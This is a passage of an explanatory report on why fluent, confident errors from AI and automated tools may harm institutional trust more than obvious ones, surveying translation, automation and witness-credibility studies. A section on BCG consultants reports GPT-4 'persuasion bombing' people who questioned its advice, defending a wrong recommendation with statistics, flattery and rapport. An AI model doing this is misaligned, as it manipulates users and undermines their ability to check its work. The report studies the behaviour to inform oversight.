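# Why fluent, confident failures can damage institutional trust more than frequent visible ones

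## What are visible and polished failures, and what is institutional trust?

Courts, ministries, hospitals and newspapers use tools that make mistakes. Speech recognisers transcribe words incorrectly, translation programs produce the wrong word, and AI language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) output false facts and sources that don't exist. Some of these mistakes are plain nonsense that any reader can spot, while others have the wording and layout of good work. One hypothesis is that rare errors that look like good work reduce an institution's trust in a tool more than frequent, obvious ones. Psychologists who study automation, philosophers who write about trust and engineers who build language models have worked on parts of this question, but they use different vocabularies, so the terms need defining first.

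In July 2022 the American news channel CNN put a segment about Donald Trump's plans on YouTube. The transcript contained lines such as "A TVERY CONFIDENT.CONWAY". The linguistics blog Language Log printed the opening lines in a post titled after one of them, *COURTHOUHAING TOGET T ROCESS.WHE*. The blogger first suspected a speech recogniser, then recalled that readers had attributed a similar case to a glitch in a stenotype, the keyboard that human captioners use. Readers could see that the text was wrong without knowing the cause or hearing the broadcast.

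The other example comes from Canada, where the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador announced a ten-year plan for the province's schools and colleges in *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025). The plan ran to 418 pages and cost $755,000, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. At least 15 of its citations were to sources that do not exist, including a 2008 National Film Board film called *Schoolyard Games*. Price (2025), in *Canada*, quoted the CBC's finding that the exact citation for the film appears in a University of Victoria style guide, whose first page warns that many of its citations are fictitious. A political scientist who spent days going through the plan described her reaction to the references as "This has to be right, this can't not be." The education department later attributed the false citations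 to AI.

A visible failure is an error that an ordinary reader or operator recognises from the output itself, as in the CNN transcript. A polished failure, such as the film, is an error whose wording, format and tone match those of correct output, so finding it takes an outside check. The film's entry had a title, a year and a producer, all in the right places, and someone had to ask the film board. The definition of a visible failure refers to an ordinary reader because the style guide's compilers would have spotted the film error at a glance. Both definitions concern only the output, so it doesn't matter whether a recogniser or a stenotype garbled the CNN text.

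### Frequency, visibility and confidence

The hypothesis conflates how often a tool errs, how easily a reader can see an error, and how confident the output sounds. Each can change while the others stay the same.

The visibility of errors varies even within one tool. ITV's *Ofcom slams subtitle blunders that turn toddlers into Ayatollahs* (2015) listed errors that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had picked out from live television subtitles. One subtitle had "lepl on" for "lemon", which no reader could take for English. Another had "they need a man" for "they need a mum", which reads naturally. A viewer who can hear the programme may catch the second error at once, but a deaf viewer who depends on the subtitles can't check them against the sound. "Ayatollahs" in place of "toddlers" falls somewhere in between, because it is a real word that only the context shows to be wrong.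 People who assess translations distinguish fluency, which is how natural the text reads, from adequacy, which is how well it keeps the meaning of the original. An error is polished when it is fluent but inadequate, as "they need a man" is.

Two tools can also make errors equally often but differ in how visible those errors are. The Language Log post explains that older speech recognisers used a dictionary of pronunciations and the probabilities of different word sequences, so even their errors were real words in a fairly plausible order. Newer "end-to-end" systems turn sound directly into characters and can print strings that are not words. If an old and a new system each get five words in a hundred wrong, they are equally accurate, but the old system's errors are harder to see. If an engineer then repairs the new system so that it garbles a line once a month instead of once a day, its errors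 become much rarer, but each one is as obvious as before.

Confidence is also a separate property. If the Newfoundland plan had marked *Schoolyard Games* with the words "could not confirm that this film exists", the film would still not exist and a reader would still have to ask the film board, but the note would have shown which entry to check. A confident tone also doesn't hide a visible error. If a program states flatly that two and two make five, readers still see the mistake. Much of the confidence in a document comes from its format. Bibliographies and subtitles have no place to mark doubt, so the garbled CNN lines looked as certain on screen as correct ones would have.

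A tool can also abstain, by declining to answer or by reporting that it does not know or could not do the task. Abstention leaves the work undone, but it doesn't give anyone a false statement.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers have defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable, and as the act of making oneself vulnerable. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) sorted these definitions using a sequence from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour where circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a tool's output, whatever one feels about the tool.

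Usage figures are weak evidence about trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A clerk may distrust a translation program but use it every day because the office has no translator. A ministry may keep a tool after a scandal because it has nothing to replace it with.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also describe it as "abuse" when designers and managers automate a function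 without due regard for how people will perform alongside the machine. That term matters for institutions because the manager who buys a tool is often not the person who has to catch its errors.

Lee and See also say that people can judge a machine by its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). People draw inferences from one to another, which is one reason why a polished failure might damage trust more than its size suggests. A misspelt title in a bibliography reveals a slip, but an invented film suggests that whatever produced the bibliography did not look its sources up, which puts every other entry in doubt.

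### Whether a tool can betray anyone

The philosopher Annette Baier would have hesitated to call any of this trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she separates trusting people from merely relying on them. People who trust someone depend on that person's good will towards them, while people who merely rely on someone may depend on that person's regular habits, fear, or motives that have nothing to do with them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, in her example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Baier also writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." After someone poisons the food in a shop, customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there and count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners away.

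On this account a speech recogniser resembles Kant's habits. It has no good will to depend on, so it can disappoint its users but cannot betray them. Disappointment and betrayal seem to call for different responses. A disappointed user has learned that a tool is less reliable than it seemed, and can lower their estimate of it. The philosopher Zac Cogley analyses betrayal as the feeling that someone has ruptured or violated an important relationship, which disappointment does not involve. One betrayal can outweigh years of good conduct. If polished failures do damage trust more than their number warrants, betrayal is a natural explanation, but only if there is someone who could have committed the betrayal.

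A user might feel betrayed by the tool itself or by the people who put their names to its output. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own, but that people may credit it with motives as it takes on human features such as speech. A user might therefore feel betrayed by a chatbot, though Baier would consider that feeling confused. I think the people are the more plausible candidates, at least in the Newfoundland case.

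Baier treats trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with something A values and leaves B some discretion in looking after it. The public in Newfoundland had left its schools in the care of a government and the plan's authors. In the later lectures *Trust*, Baier says that trust involves believing in the other party's competence as well as their good will. An invented citation gives readers grounds to doubt both, since the people responsible failed to check it and perhaps did not care to.

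### Trust in the tool and trust in the institution

Institutional trust is an institution's settled willingness to use a tool's output without redoing the work. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, but the definition here uses willingness because an institution has no feelings to measure, only rules and habits about who checks what. Public trust is outsiders' confidence in the institution itself, though social scientists often call this "institutional trust" too. It matters most to institutions whose work is to inform or decide. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the legitimacy of any information source, including a government, depends on whether people believe it is credible.

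The Newfoundland errors affected both kinds of trust. The department hired a research and editing firm to review every reference and promised human verification wherever government uses AI, so it was no longer willing to accept such output unchecked. The local broadcaster VOCM reported that the head of the province's teachers' association remained optimistic about the plan but thought teachers now had to look at its recommendations "with a different lens". One kind of trust can also fall without the other. An editor who finds an invented source before publication may stop using the tool without the public ever hearing about it.

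That editor is an overseer, meaning a person or body responsible for the quality of a tool's work, such as a reviewer, an auditor or a judge. A legible failure is one that an overseer can recognise and locate with little effort. Visible failures are usually legible. A polished failure can be nearly as legible if the tool provides a way to check it, such as a link from each reference to the page it cites.

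### Calibration, with an example

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Trust calibration is the match between how far people trust a tool and how reliable it is. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a tool's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them.

Suppose a pensions office puts 100 questions to a language model. The model states 90% certainty for every answer, but only 70 are right, so it is poorly calibrated. Staff who accept that figure expect 90 right answers and overtrust the model. Staff who have learned to expect 70 have well-calibrated trust in a poorly calibrated model. Staff who expect only 40 distrust it and will waste time redoing correct answers.

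The staff can learn the true figure only from the errors they catch. The detection rate, written *d*, is the share of errors that people catch in ordinary use. If the 30 wrong answers are mostly visible, *d* might be 0.9. The staff then catch 27 of them, and the model appears to be right 73 times in 100. If the wrong answers are polished, *d* might be 0.1. The staff then catch 3, and the model appears to be right 97 times in 100. In general, a tool with error rate *e* appears to be right 1 − *de* of the time but is actually right 1 − *e* of the time. The two models are equally accurate, but the office has reason to trust the one with polished errors far more.

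### The claim in testable form

Discovery is the moment when someone inside or outside the institution learns that an accepted output was wrong. Readers discover a visible failure almost as soon as they receive the output, but a polished failure can remain undetected in a document for weeks or even permanently. The hypothesis therefore needs separate predictions for the periods before and after discovery.

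Readers often miss fluent errors. Until an institution discovers them, it will probably trust a tool with polished errors more, and check it less, than an equally accurate tool with visible errors. During that time, the polished errors damage the institution's work but not its trust in the tool. Evidence that institutions are equally wary of both tools would count against this prediction.

Once people discover a polished error, it should damage trust more than an equally serious visible error would, because people tend to punish exposed overconfidence. The strong version of the hypothesis adds that a few polished errors damage trust more than many visible ones.

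The size of a fall in trust is a poor test of whether polished errors do special damage. Suppose the pensions office learns the true accuracy of both models. Its estimate for the model with polished errors drops from 97 to 70 right answers, and its estimate for the other drops from 73 to 70. The first fall is nine times as large, but the office has only corrected a mistake and now trusts both models equally and about the right amount. Polished errors do special damage only if trust ends up lower than the tool's reliability warrants, or at least lower than trust in an equally accurate tool whose errors were always visible. An office that expected 50 right answers from a model that gives 70 would meet the first condition. A fair comparison also has to involve the same kind of discoverer, since an error found by a journalist may damage trust more than the same error found by a colleague.

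The total loss of trust also depends on how often people discover the errors. Suppose a polished error, once found, reduces trust ten times as much as a visible one, but people find only one polished error in twenty. On average, each polished error then reduces trust half as much as a visible one. Even if the prediction about the period after discovery is correct, institutions could still lose more trust over the years in tools whose errors they can see.

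## Do people notice errors in fluent, confident output?

Whether institutions overtrust tools with polished errors depends on the detection rate, *d*. If people catch fluent errors about as often as garbled ones, polish makes little difference. Machine translation is a good place to measure this because the people who most need a translation can't read the original. They can tell whether the English is fluent, but not whether the translation is accurate.

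Changes in translation software have also separated the two kinds of error. Until about 2016, most systems were statistical. They cut a sentence into short phrases, picked a likely translation for each from a large store of translated text, and joined the pieces in the most probable order for the target language. This often left visible errors, such as scrambled word order or verbs that did not agree with their subjects. A neural system writes the translation one word at a time, choosing each word based on both the source sentence and the words already written. The words already written keep the sentence grammatical even where the source has too little influence on it.

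*Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) cites evidence that neural translation systems write more fluently than their predecessors but can produce smooth text unrelated to the input when they have too little training data or the text comes from an unfamiliar field. The paper also mentions that Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in October 2017 because Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". A reader who saw only the words "attack them" could not tell that the translation was wrong.

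### Two translation experiments

Martindale and Carpuat recruited American adults through a survey company and showed each of them five translated news passages, presented as the work of a single system. Participants rated their trust in each translation and in the system, then read a human translation of the same passage and reported whether their trust had changed. The first three translations and the fifth were good and the same for everyone. For the fourth, 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw a disfluent one, and 28 saw a misleading one that read well but meant something different from the original. All 89 people in the analysis had passed comprehension questions on the good passages.

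The disfluent translation reduced trust in the system more than the misleading one did, although the researchers had expected the opposite. An earlier experiment on face recognition had found that people lose more trust in a tool when they have accepted its wrong answer than when they have rejected it. Trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent translation, then returned to its earlier level at the next good one. After the misleading translation it fell by 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Participants' trust in the misleading translation itself rose from 3.00 to 3.11 after they had read the human version that contradicted it. The rise was well within chance, but the researchers had expected a fall.

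This is hard to explain unless many participants missed the contradiction, a possibility Martindale and Carpuat raise. Their comprehension question confirmed that people had absorbed the false meaning of the misleading passage. No question tested whether they had understood the human translation, so some may never have realised that the system had misled them. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether people forgive fluent errors or fail to notice them even with the correct text in front of them.

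There are other reasons for caution. The disfluent passage was so garbled that half of the people who had understood all the good passages got its comprehension question wrong, so trust may have fallen because the text was useless rather than because it was ungrammatical. Trust in the system also fell somewhat in all three groups after the third passage, a good translation, apparently because people found it hard to follow. The study was also a small pilot, with groups of 28 and 29. With ratings this scattered, the misleading and control groups would have had to differ by roughly 0.8 of a point for the result to be statistically significant. Participants saw only one example of each error and had nothing at stake.

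*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, including Martindale and Carpuat, 2025) reports a later experiment in which people had to use the translations. It analysed the answers of 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find a lost item. She had left four messages, shown in Spanish with an English translation. For each message, visitors judged the translation, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and rated their confidence in the choice. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

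The first and last translations were correct, and the two in between contained errors. One group of visitors got clumsy but harmless wording, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a sentence about a string instrument. Another group got errors of meaning that did not affect the choice of picture, and the third got errors of meaning that pointed to the wrong picture. One of these last translations read "Write letters and signs of many languages", although in the Spanish, the writer stepped on the letters. The right picture showed a floor with characters spread across it, and the wrong one showed handwritten notes on a wall.

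Visitors noticed different errors depending on how much Spanish they knew. In the table, "noticed" means they rated the faulty translations significantly worse than the correct ones.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Noticed clumsy wording | Noticed errors of meaning | Chose worse after harmful errors of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (36 visitors) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some (353 visitors) | Yes | No | Yes |
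| None (63 visitors) | No | No | Yes |

Most visitors knew some Spanish and had the original on the screen, but that was not enough to protect them. In the researchers' statistical model, harmful errors divided the odds of a correct choice by about nine (an effect of −2.18 on a log-odds scale). Someone who would normally choose correctly nine times in ten would drop to roughly an even chance. Visitors' confidence did not change with the type of error, so they felt about as sure of their choices even when the translation misled them.

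Surprisingly, visitors who knew no Spanish missed even the clumsy wording, which English speakers who also knew no Spanish had spotted when the researchers tested their materials. The testers were judging the English, while the visitors were trying to find a lost item, and people who are busy using a text may miss errors they would see if they looked for them. The group of visitors who knew no Spanish was fairly small, though, so the result may not hold up.

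Afterwards, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 2.81 after clumsy wording, 2.90 after harmful errors of meaning and 3.00 after harmless ones. Both lower scores differed significantly from 3.00 but not from each other. Clumsy wording therefore reduced willingness although it did no harm, while errors of meaning seem to have reduced it only when they led visitors to choose a wrong answer and the visitors then learned it was wrong. The scores don't indicate that a polished error that has had consequences reduces willingness more than a visible one. But the differences are less than a fifth of a point, and visitors who learned that they had picked the wrong picture may have blamed themselves. Xiao and colleagues also caution that the stakes were low and that museum visitors who volunteer for a study may read more carefully than most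 people.

The researchers conclude that people without good Spanish relied on the translations because they had no way to assess them, not because they were sure the translations were right. Visitors who met harmful errors were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but the comparison did not help them. Similarly, a manager who has to approve a report in a field they don't know may be well aware that someone should check it but have no way to do so.

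### When the tool says how sure it is

The translations in these experiments came without any statement of confidence. A confidence score for each answer could warn people which answers to check, but only if the scores are accurate or people can tell when they aren't. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can recognize inaccurate scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*.

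Participants guessed whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer 70% of the time. Three groups of 42 people saw confidence scores that averaged 60%, 70% and 80% respectively, so the tool was well calibrated only for the 70% group. After ten practice photographs, with no feedback on who had been right, participants said whether they thought the AI was overconfident, underconfident or about right.

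Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, below the 33% expected from picking one of the three options at random. Over the next 30 photographs, this group adopted the AI's advice 69.6% of the time, against 57.0% in the well-calibrated group, and followed wrong advice more often (41.3% against 28.2%). The AI's help raised their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 points for the well-calibrated group. The groups reported similar levels of trust in the AI, even though the inflated confidence scores had led people to rely on it more.

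The participants could hardly have done better. Even with feedback, ten photographs are too few to distinguish a tool that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, because the better tool will get seven or fewer right about one time in three. An institution sees many more cases, but they help only if someone records which answers turned out to be wrong.

In a second experiment, with 126 new participants, the researchers told people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. They followed its wrong advice less often than people had in the first experiment, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not significantly more than the rise without the warning.

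The warning also lowered trust in the AI's answers, not only in its confidence scores. Participants who used the overconfident AI rated their trust in its predictions at 4.42 on average, against 5.01 for the well-calibrated AI, although both were right equally often. The underconfident AI also scored 4.42, so Li and colleagues found that trust was lower when confidence scores didn't match performance, but no lower for overconfidence than for underconfidence. The researchers had also told participants about the problem in advance, which is a gentler way to learn about it than finding an error in work they had already signed.

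### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Errors were common in all of these experiments. Half of the museum translations and three in ten of the AI's answers about cities were faulty. Institutions tend to rely on tools that make far fewer mistakes, and people are worse at catching errors when errors are rare.

People miss errors partly because they stop looking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs. Complacency sets in when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and it affects experts as well as novices. Someone who has checked a hundred outputs and found nothing wrong will naturally turn to the work piling up elsewhere, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* may have done while their ship drifted off course.

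Institutions can make this worse. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites researchers who reported in March 2026 that service workers failed to check AI-generated text mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. A worker in that situation gains nothing from checking and loses time they could spend on work that somebody will notice.

The other reason is that people who do look still miss things. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often it was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists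 and American airport screeners are also prone to it, and that it is hard to reduce.

The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching luggage for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

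Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why people miss rare targets. People may come to expect that there is nothing to find, so they lean towards answering "absent". Eye-tracking studies show that they often never look directly at a rare target, and that when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested a simpler explanation, that people's minds wander. They had 60 people look for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays, and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If the same is true in offices, telling reviewers to be careful may achieve little, because people don't choose to let their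 minds wander.

These results mean that the detection rate *d* tends to fall as the error rate *e* falls. Suppose the pensions office checks 1,000 answers from a model that is wrong half the time, and its staff miss errors at the rate Wolfe found for common targets. They let 35 of the 500 wrong answers through. If a better model gives only 10 wrong answers and the staff miss them at the rate for rare targets, 3 get through. The better model still does far less harm, but each of its errors is about four times as likely to get through. The staff, who catch only seven errors in a thousand answers, also get little practice at finding them and have little reason to suspect that there are more.

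Proofreading may well be harder than these searches. A T looks different from an L, and a knife in a suitcase looks different from a hairdryer, so the searchers in these experiments missed targets they could have recognised if they had looked properly. In this report's terms, they missed visible failures. An invented reference looks just like a real one however long the reader studies it. Readers checking polished output can miss errors through inattention, and they can also fail to recognise errors they look at directly.

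### Professionals who check AI text

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* studied people with much more training and much more to lose than museum visitors or online volunteers. Its 2023 experiment involved 758 staff of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, whose results could affect their bonuses. Some worked with GPT-4, then the most capable model available to them, and others worked without AI.

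About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task the researchers knew suited GPT-4. Those with AI did better work in less time. The other 373 advised a fictitious company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. The researchers designed this problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone only pasted in the materials. The spreadsheet appeared to hold everything needed, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

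Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants found the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 and training in how to use it, 60% did, though the difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. The consultants with AI also spent less time on the problem. All of them had the interview notes, so they had the information they needed to catch the mistake.

The researchers then had other BCG consultants and business students grade the recommendations for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence on a scale from 1 to 10, without telling them the right answer. Recommendations written with AI scored higher, even when they were wrong. Wrong answers written without AI averaged 5.3, and the researchers estimated that AI added between 1.4 and 1.8 points to a wrong answer's score. That puts wrong answers written with AI at around 7, above the average of 6.0 for right answers written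 without it. A manager who reads a recommendation without redoing the analysis is in much the same position as those graders, and AI makes the quality of the argument a worse guide to whether the recommendation is right.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers used a single problem, chosen so that GPT-4 would fail. Models have also improved a lot since 2023, and a current one might well solve the brand problem. But the graders' preference for well-written wrong answers doesn't depend on which problems the model gets wrong, so it should also apply to the errors newer models still make.

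Some of the consultants did question what GPT-4 told them. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and four other researchers, follows 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's advice on which of a company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts in all. Walsh summarizes their findings in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article for MIT's business school, where Kellogg teaches.

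When a consultant questioned the advice, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics supporting its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, its replies became apologetic and flattering and promised greater effort, but still recommended the same brand. Further questions produced a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing". Randazzo worries that users will be persuaded or worn down into accepting a wrong answer, although Walsh does not report how many consultants were.

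Stackpole (2026), writing about the same research in the *Harvard Business Review*, gives the number of consultants as 244 rather than 72. The two figures are probably compatible. In the larger BCG experiment, 244 people worked on the brand problem with GPT-4, and the 72 may be those who tried to check its answers. The 4,339 prompts would then average about 18 per person instead of an implausible 60. If this is right, about seven in ten of the consultants never challenged the model in the conversation, which seems at least as worrying as what happened to those who did.

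The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model was out of date and that the problem may not have had a correct answer. He says that as a business student he might also have defended his approach against a professor's judgment, and he calls the label "persuasion bombing" a cheap rhetorical tactic. His doubt about the correct answer looks weak if the problem came from the larger experiment, where more than four in five of the consultants without AI chose the same brand. His point about the model's age is stronger, because newer chatbots may respond to a challenge differently. According to Axios, anyone who has corrected a chatbot knows the opposite reaction, in which it immediately says it was wrong and then often makes another mistake.

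Neither reaction gives the user a reliable check, because the second answer comes from the same model in the same conversation. The consultants would have done better to go back to the interview notes.

People who have done the work themselves are better placed to notice errors. Axios reports on a Yale School of Medicine study, published in May 2026, in which first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The quality of their notes generally held up, even though the drafts often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had a symptom. The students could compare the drafts with their own notes. A doctor who later read only an AI draft would see a tidy note, with nothing to prompt a search for missing details.

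## Does a confident error cost more trust than a hesitant one once it is found?

How sure people sound is often a fair guide to whether they are right. A colleague who says a meeting is definitely at three is more likely to have checked the calendar than one who says "three, I think." In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) set up games in which pairs of people earned money by identifying a target together, although only one of them had good information about it. In a face-identification task, people who knew they were right were confident, and their confidence persuaded their partners.

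Psychologists use the term "presumption of calibration" for listeners' habit of assuming that a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's accuracy. Once listeners have evidence of how well the two have matched, they go by that evidence instead. According to a rival account, the confidence heuristic, people use confidence as a mental shortcut and keep following confident speakers even when the record gives them reason not to.

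Both accounts predict that a confident speaker has the advantage until someone discovers an error, but they differ on what happens next. If listeners presume calibration, they learn from a confident error both that the claim was wrong and that the speaker's confidence is a poor guide to everything else the speaker said. A hesitant speaker who makes the same error loses less trust, because the hesitation was justified.

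### Witnesses who were sure and wrong

The psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues tested these predictions in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes their two experiments. In one, 48 students read a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being unsure. In half the transcripts, the witness also got a time wrong by an hour and a half.

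Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when the witness made no mistake, but less credible when the witness got the time wrong. An uncertain prosecution witness who had made a mistake was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a sure one who had made none.

Only about twelve students read each of the four versions of the transcript, but the result held up in the other experiment. There, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one, and at first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the readers found the uncertain one more credible. The mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, but they still made readers doubt the confident witness's account of it.

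*The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) reports two more experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident. People preferred the witness whose confidence had matched the facts. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed.

The confident and hesitant witnesses both gave coherent accounts, and it took outside evidence to show that either was wrong. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of confidence. They support the idea that, among errors this hard to spot, a confident one damages trust more than a hesitant one once someone finds it. They don't show how either compares with an error that anyone could see, because no witness gave an incoherent account.

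People also need spare attention to hold misplaced confidence against someone. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a study of preschoolers, describes an earlier experiment in which two witnesses were each right once and wrong once. One sounded sure both times, while the other sounded sure only when she was right. Both then made new statements with full confidence. Adults who could concentrate believed the witness whose confidence had matched her accuracy. Children aged five and six believed the one who had always sounded sure, and so did adults who had to keep something else in mind. An official with a stack of reports to approve may likewise know that a tool has been confidently wrong before and still find its next confident answer convincing.

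### When checking has a price

The people in the witness experiments had no stake in the answer and learned about the errors without having to look for them. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, changed both conditions. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess the weights of people in ten head-and-shoulders photographs. Better guesses improved their chances of winning $100. After each guess, participants received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, and could then revise their estimate.

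For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong by 20 to 40 pounds. On average, confident advisers said they were 95% certain and hesitant ones said they were 30% certain. Participants saw the true weight after each photograph. For the last five, every adviser gave correct advice without a confidence figure, and participants got no feedback. Participants then rated their adviser's competence, reliability and similar qualities.

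Participants said they trusted confident advisers more than hesitant ones if the advisers had been right (4.00 against 3.67), but less if they had been wrong (2.23 against 2.84). The adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how much participants used the advice. On average, they moved their estimates 84% of the way towards the figure of an adviser who had been right and 54% of the way towards that of one who had been wrong. Sah and colleagues suggest that the ratings may capture conscious opinions, while changes in the estimates may also reflect influences that people don't notice. They add that their measure of influence may have been less reliable than the ratings.

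In a second study, with 377 people and five photographs, only some participants learned for free whether the adviser was right. As before, they rated wrong advisers lower if the advisers had been confident (2.39) than if they had been hesitant (2.98). Participants who got no feedback at all rated confident advisers at 3.54 and hesitant ones at 3.20. Learning of the errors therefore seems to have lowered ratings of confident advisers by about 1.15 points and of hesitant ones by about 0.2. Some of that gap comes from the confident advisers' higher starting point, but a correction of inflated trust would not explain why they ended up below hesitant advisers who had been wrong just as often.

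Without feedback, participants moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way towards a hesitant one's. The accuracy of the advice made no difference because they couldn't check it. Even so, they seem to have only partly assumed that an adviser's confidence matched their accuracy. They rated confident, accurate advisers well below the 4.41 that such advisers received when people could see that they were right.

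The remaining participants could buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket, and could earn at most two tickets per photograph. Those with a hesitant adviser bought feedback on an average of 1.58 of the five photographs, and those with a confident adviser on 0.63. In this group, Sah and colleagues found no significant difference in credibility between confident and hesitant advisers, whether the advice was right or wrong. Confident advisers were more persuasive, mainly among the participants who never bought feedback.

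A confident tone can therefore lower the detection rate *d* as well as increase the loss of trust when an error is found. A reader who has to spend an afternoon in a library to verify a reference is more like the participants who had to pay for the answer than those who got it for free. Such readers may penalize the confident errors they find, yet rarely find any.

### Confidence as a commitment

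The presumption of calibration explains why a confident error should make people doubt a speaker's other claims. *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) suggests why people might also want to punish the speaker for it. Listeners can't check most of what they hear, so they need some assurance that speakers aren't wasting their time or deceiving them. A speaker who sounds sure accepts a loss of reputation if the message proves unreliable, and that risk gives listeners a reason to believe the message. If listeners never imposed the loss, anyone could sound sure about anything without risk, and confidence would no longer be much of a reason to believe a speaker.

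In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident adviser and a hesitant one. They were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but after learning that the advice was bad, they trusted the hesitant one more. Both advisers were equally wrong, so the difference came from how they presented the advice.

Vullioud and colleagues also had some participants choose between advisers who differed in confidence, and others between advisers who differed in competence. Participants followed the confident adviser in the first case and the competent one in the second. When the advice turned out to be bad, trust in the confident adviser fell further. If the same applies to tools, the amount of trust an error destroys should depend on why people relied on the tool. An office that chose a translation program for its good results over several years should lose less trust after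 a mistake than an office that accepted a report because it sounded authoritative.

A program may not be able to commit itself to a claim the way a person can. A language model doesn't care about its reputation, but the company that sells it and the ministry that publishes its output do care about theirs. Readers may still react to a model's confident sentences as they have learned to react to confident people. Or they may direct their anger at the company or the ministry, because those can suffer consequences for the error.

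If confidence is a promise, a speaker who had good reason to be confident should get some credit even when wrong. MacCoun and colleagues had found this in an experiment with 105 participants, who regained faith in a confident witness once they learned that his mistake was justified. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, repeated the experiment online with 108 people and added a new one with 109.

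In both experiments, two witnesses to a car accident identified the same man as a passenger, one with confidence and one without. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6, then rated it again after learning whether the identification was right, and once more after learning what the witnesses had been able to see. In the repeated experiment, the witnesses had picked the wrong man, but the real passenger was his identical twin. In the new one, they had picked the right man, but security footage showed that he had kept his back turned the whole time, so they could not have seen his face.

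| | Before any feedback | After learning whether the witness was right | After learning what the witness could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong with good evidence: confident witness | 4.38 | 2.67 | 4.07 |
| Wrong with good evidence: hesitant witness | 3.79 | 4.10 | 3.94 |
| Right with poor evidence: confident witness | 4.42 | 4.79 | 3.43 |
| Right with poor evidence: hesitant witness | 4.03 | 4.10 | 3.94 |

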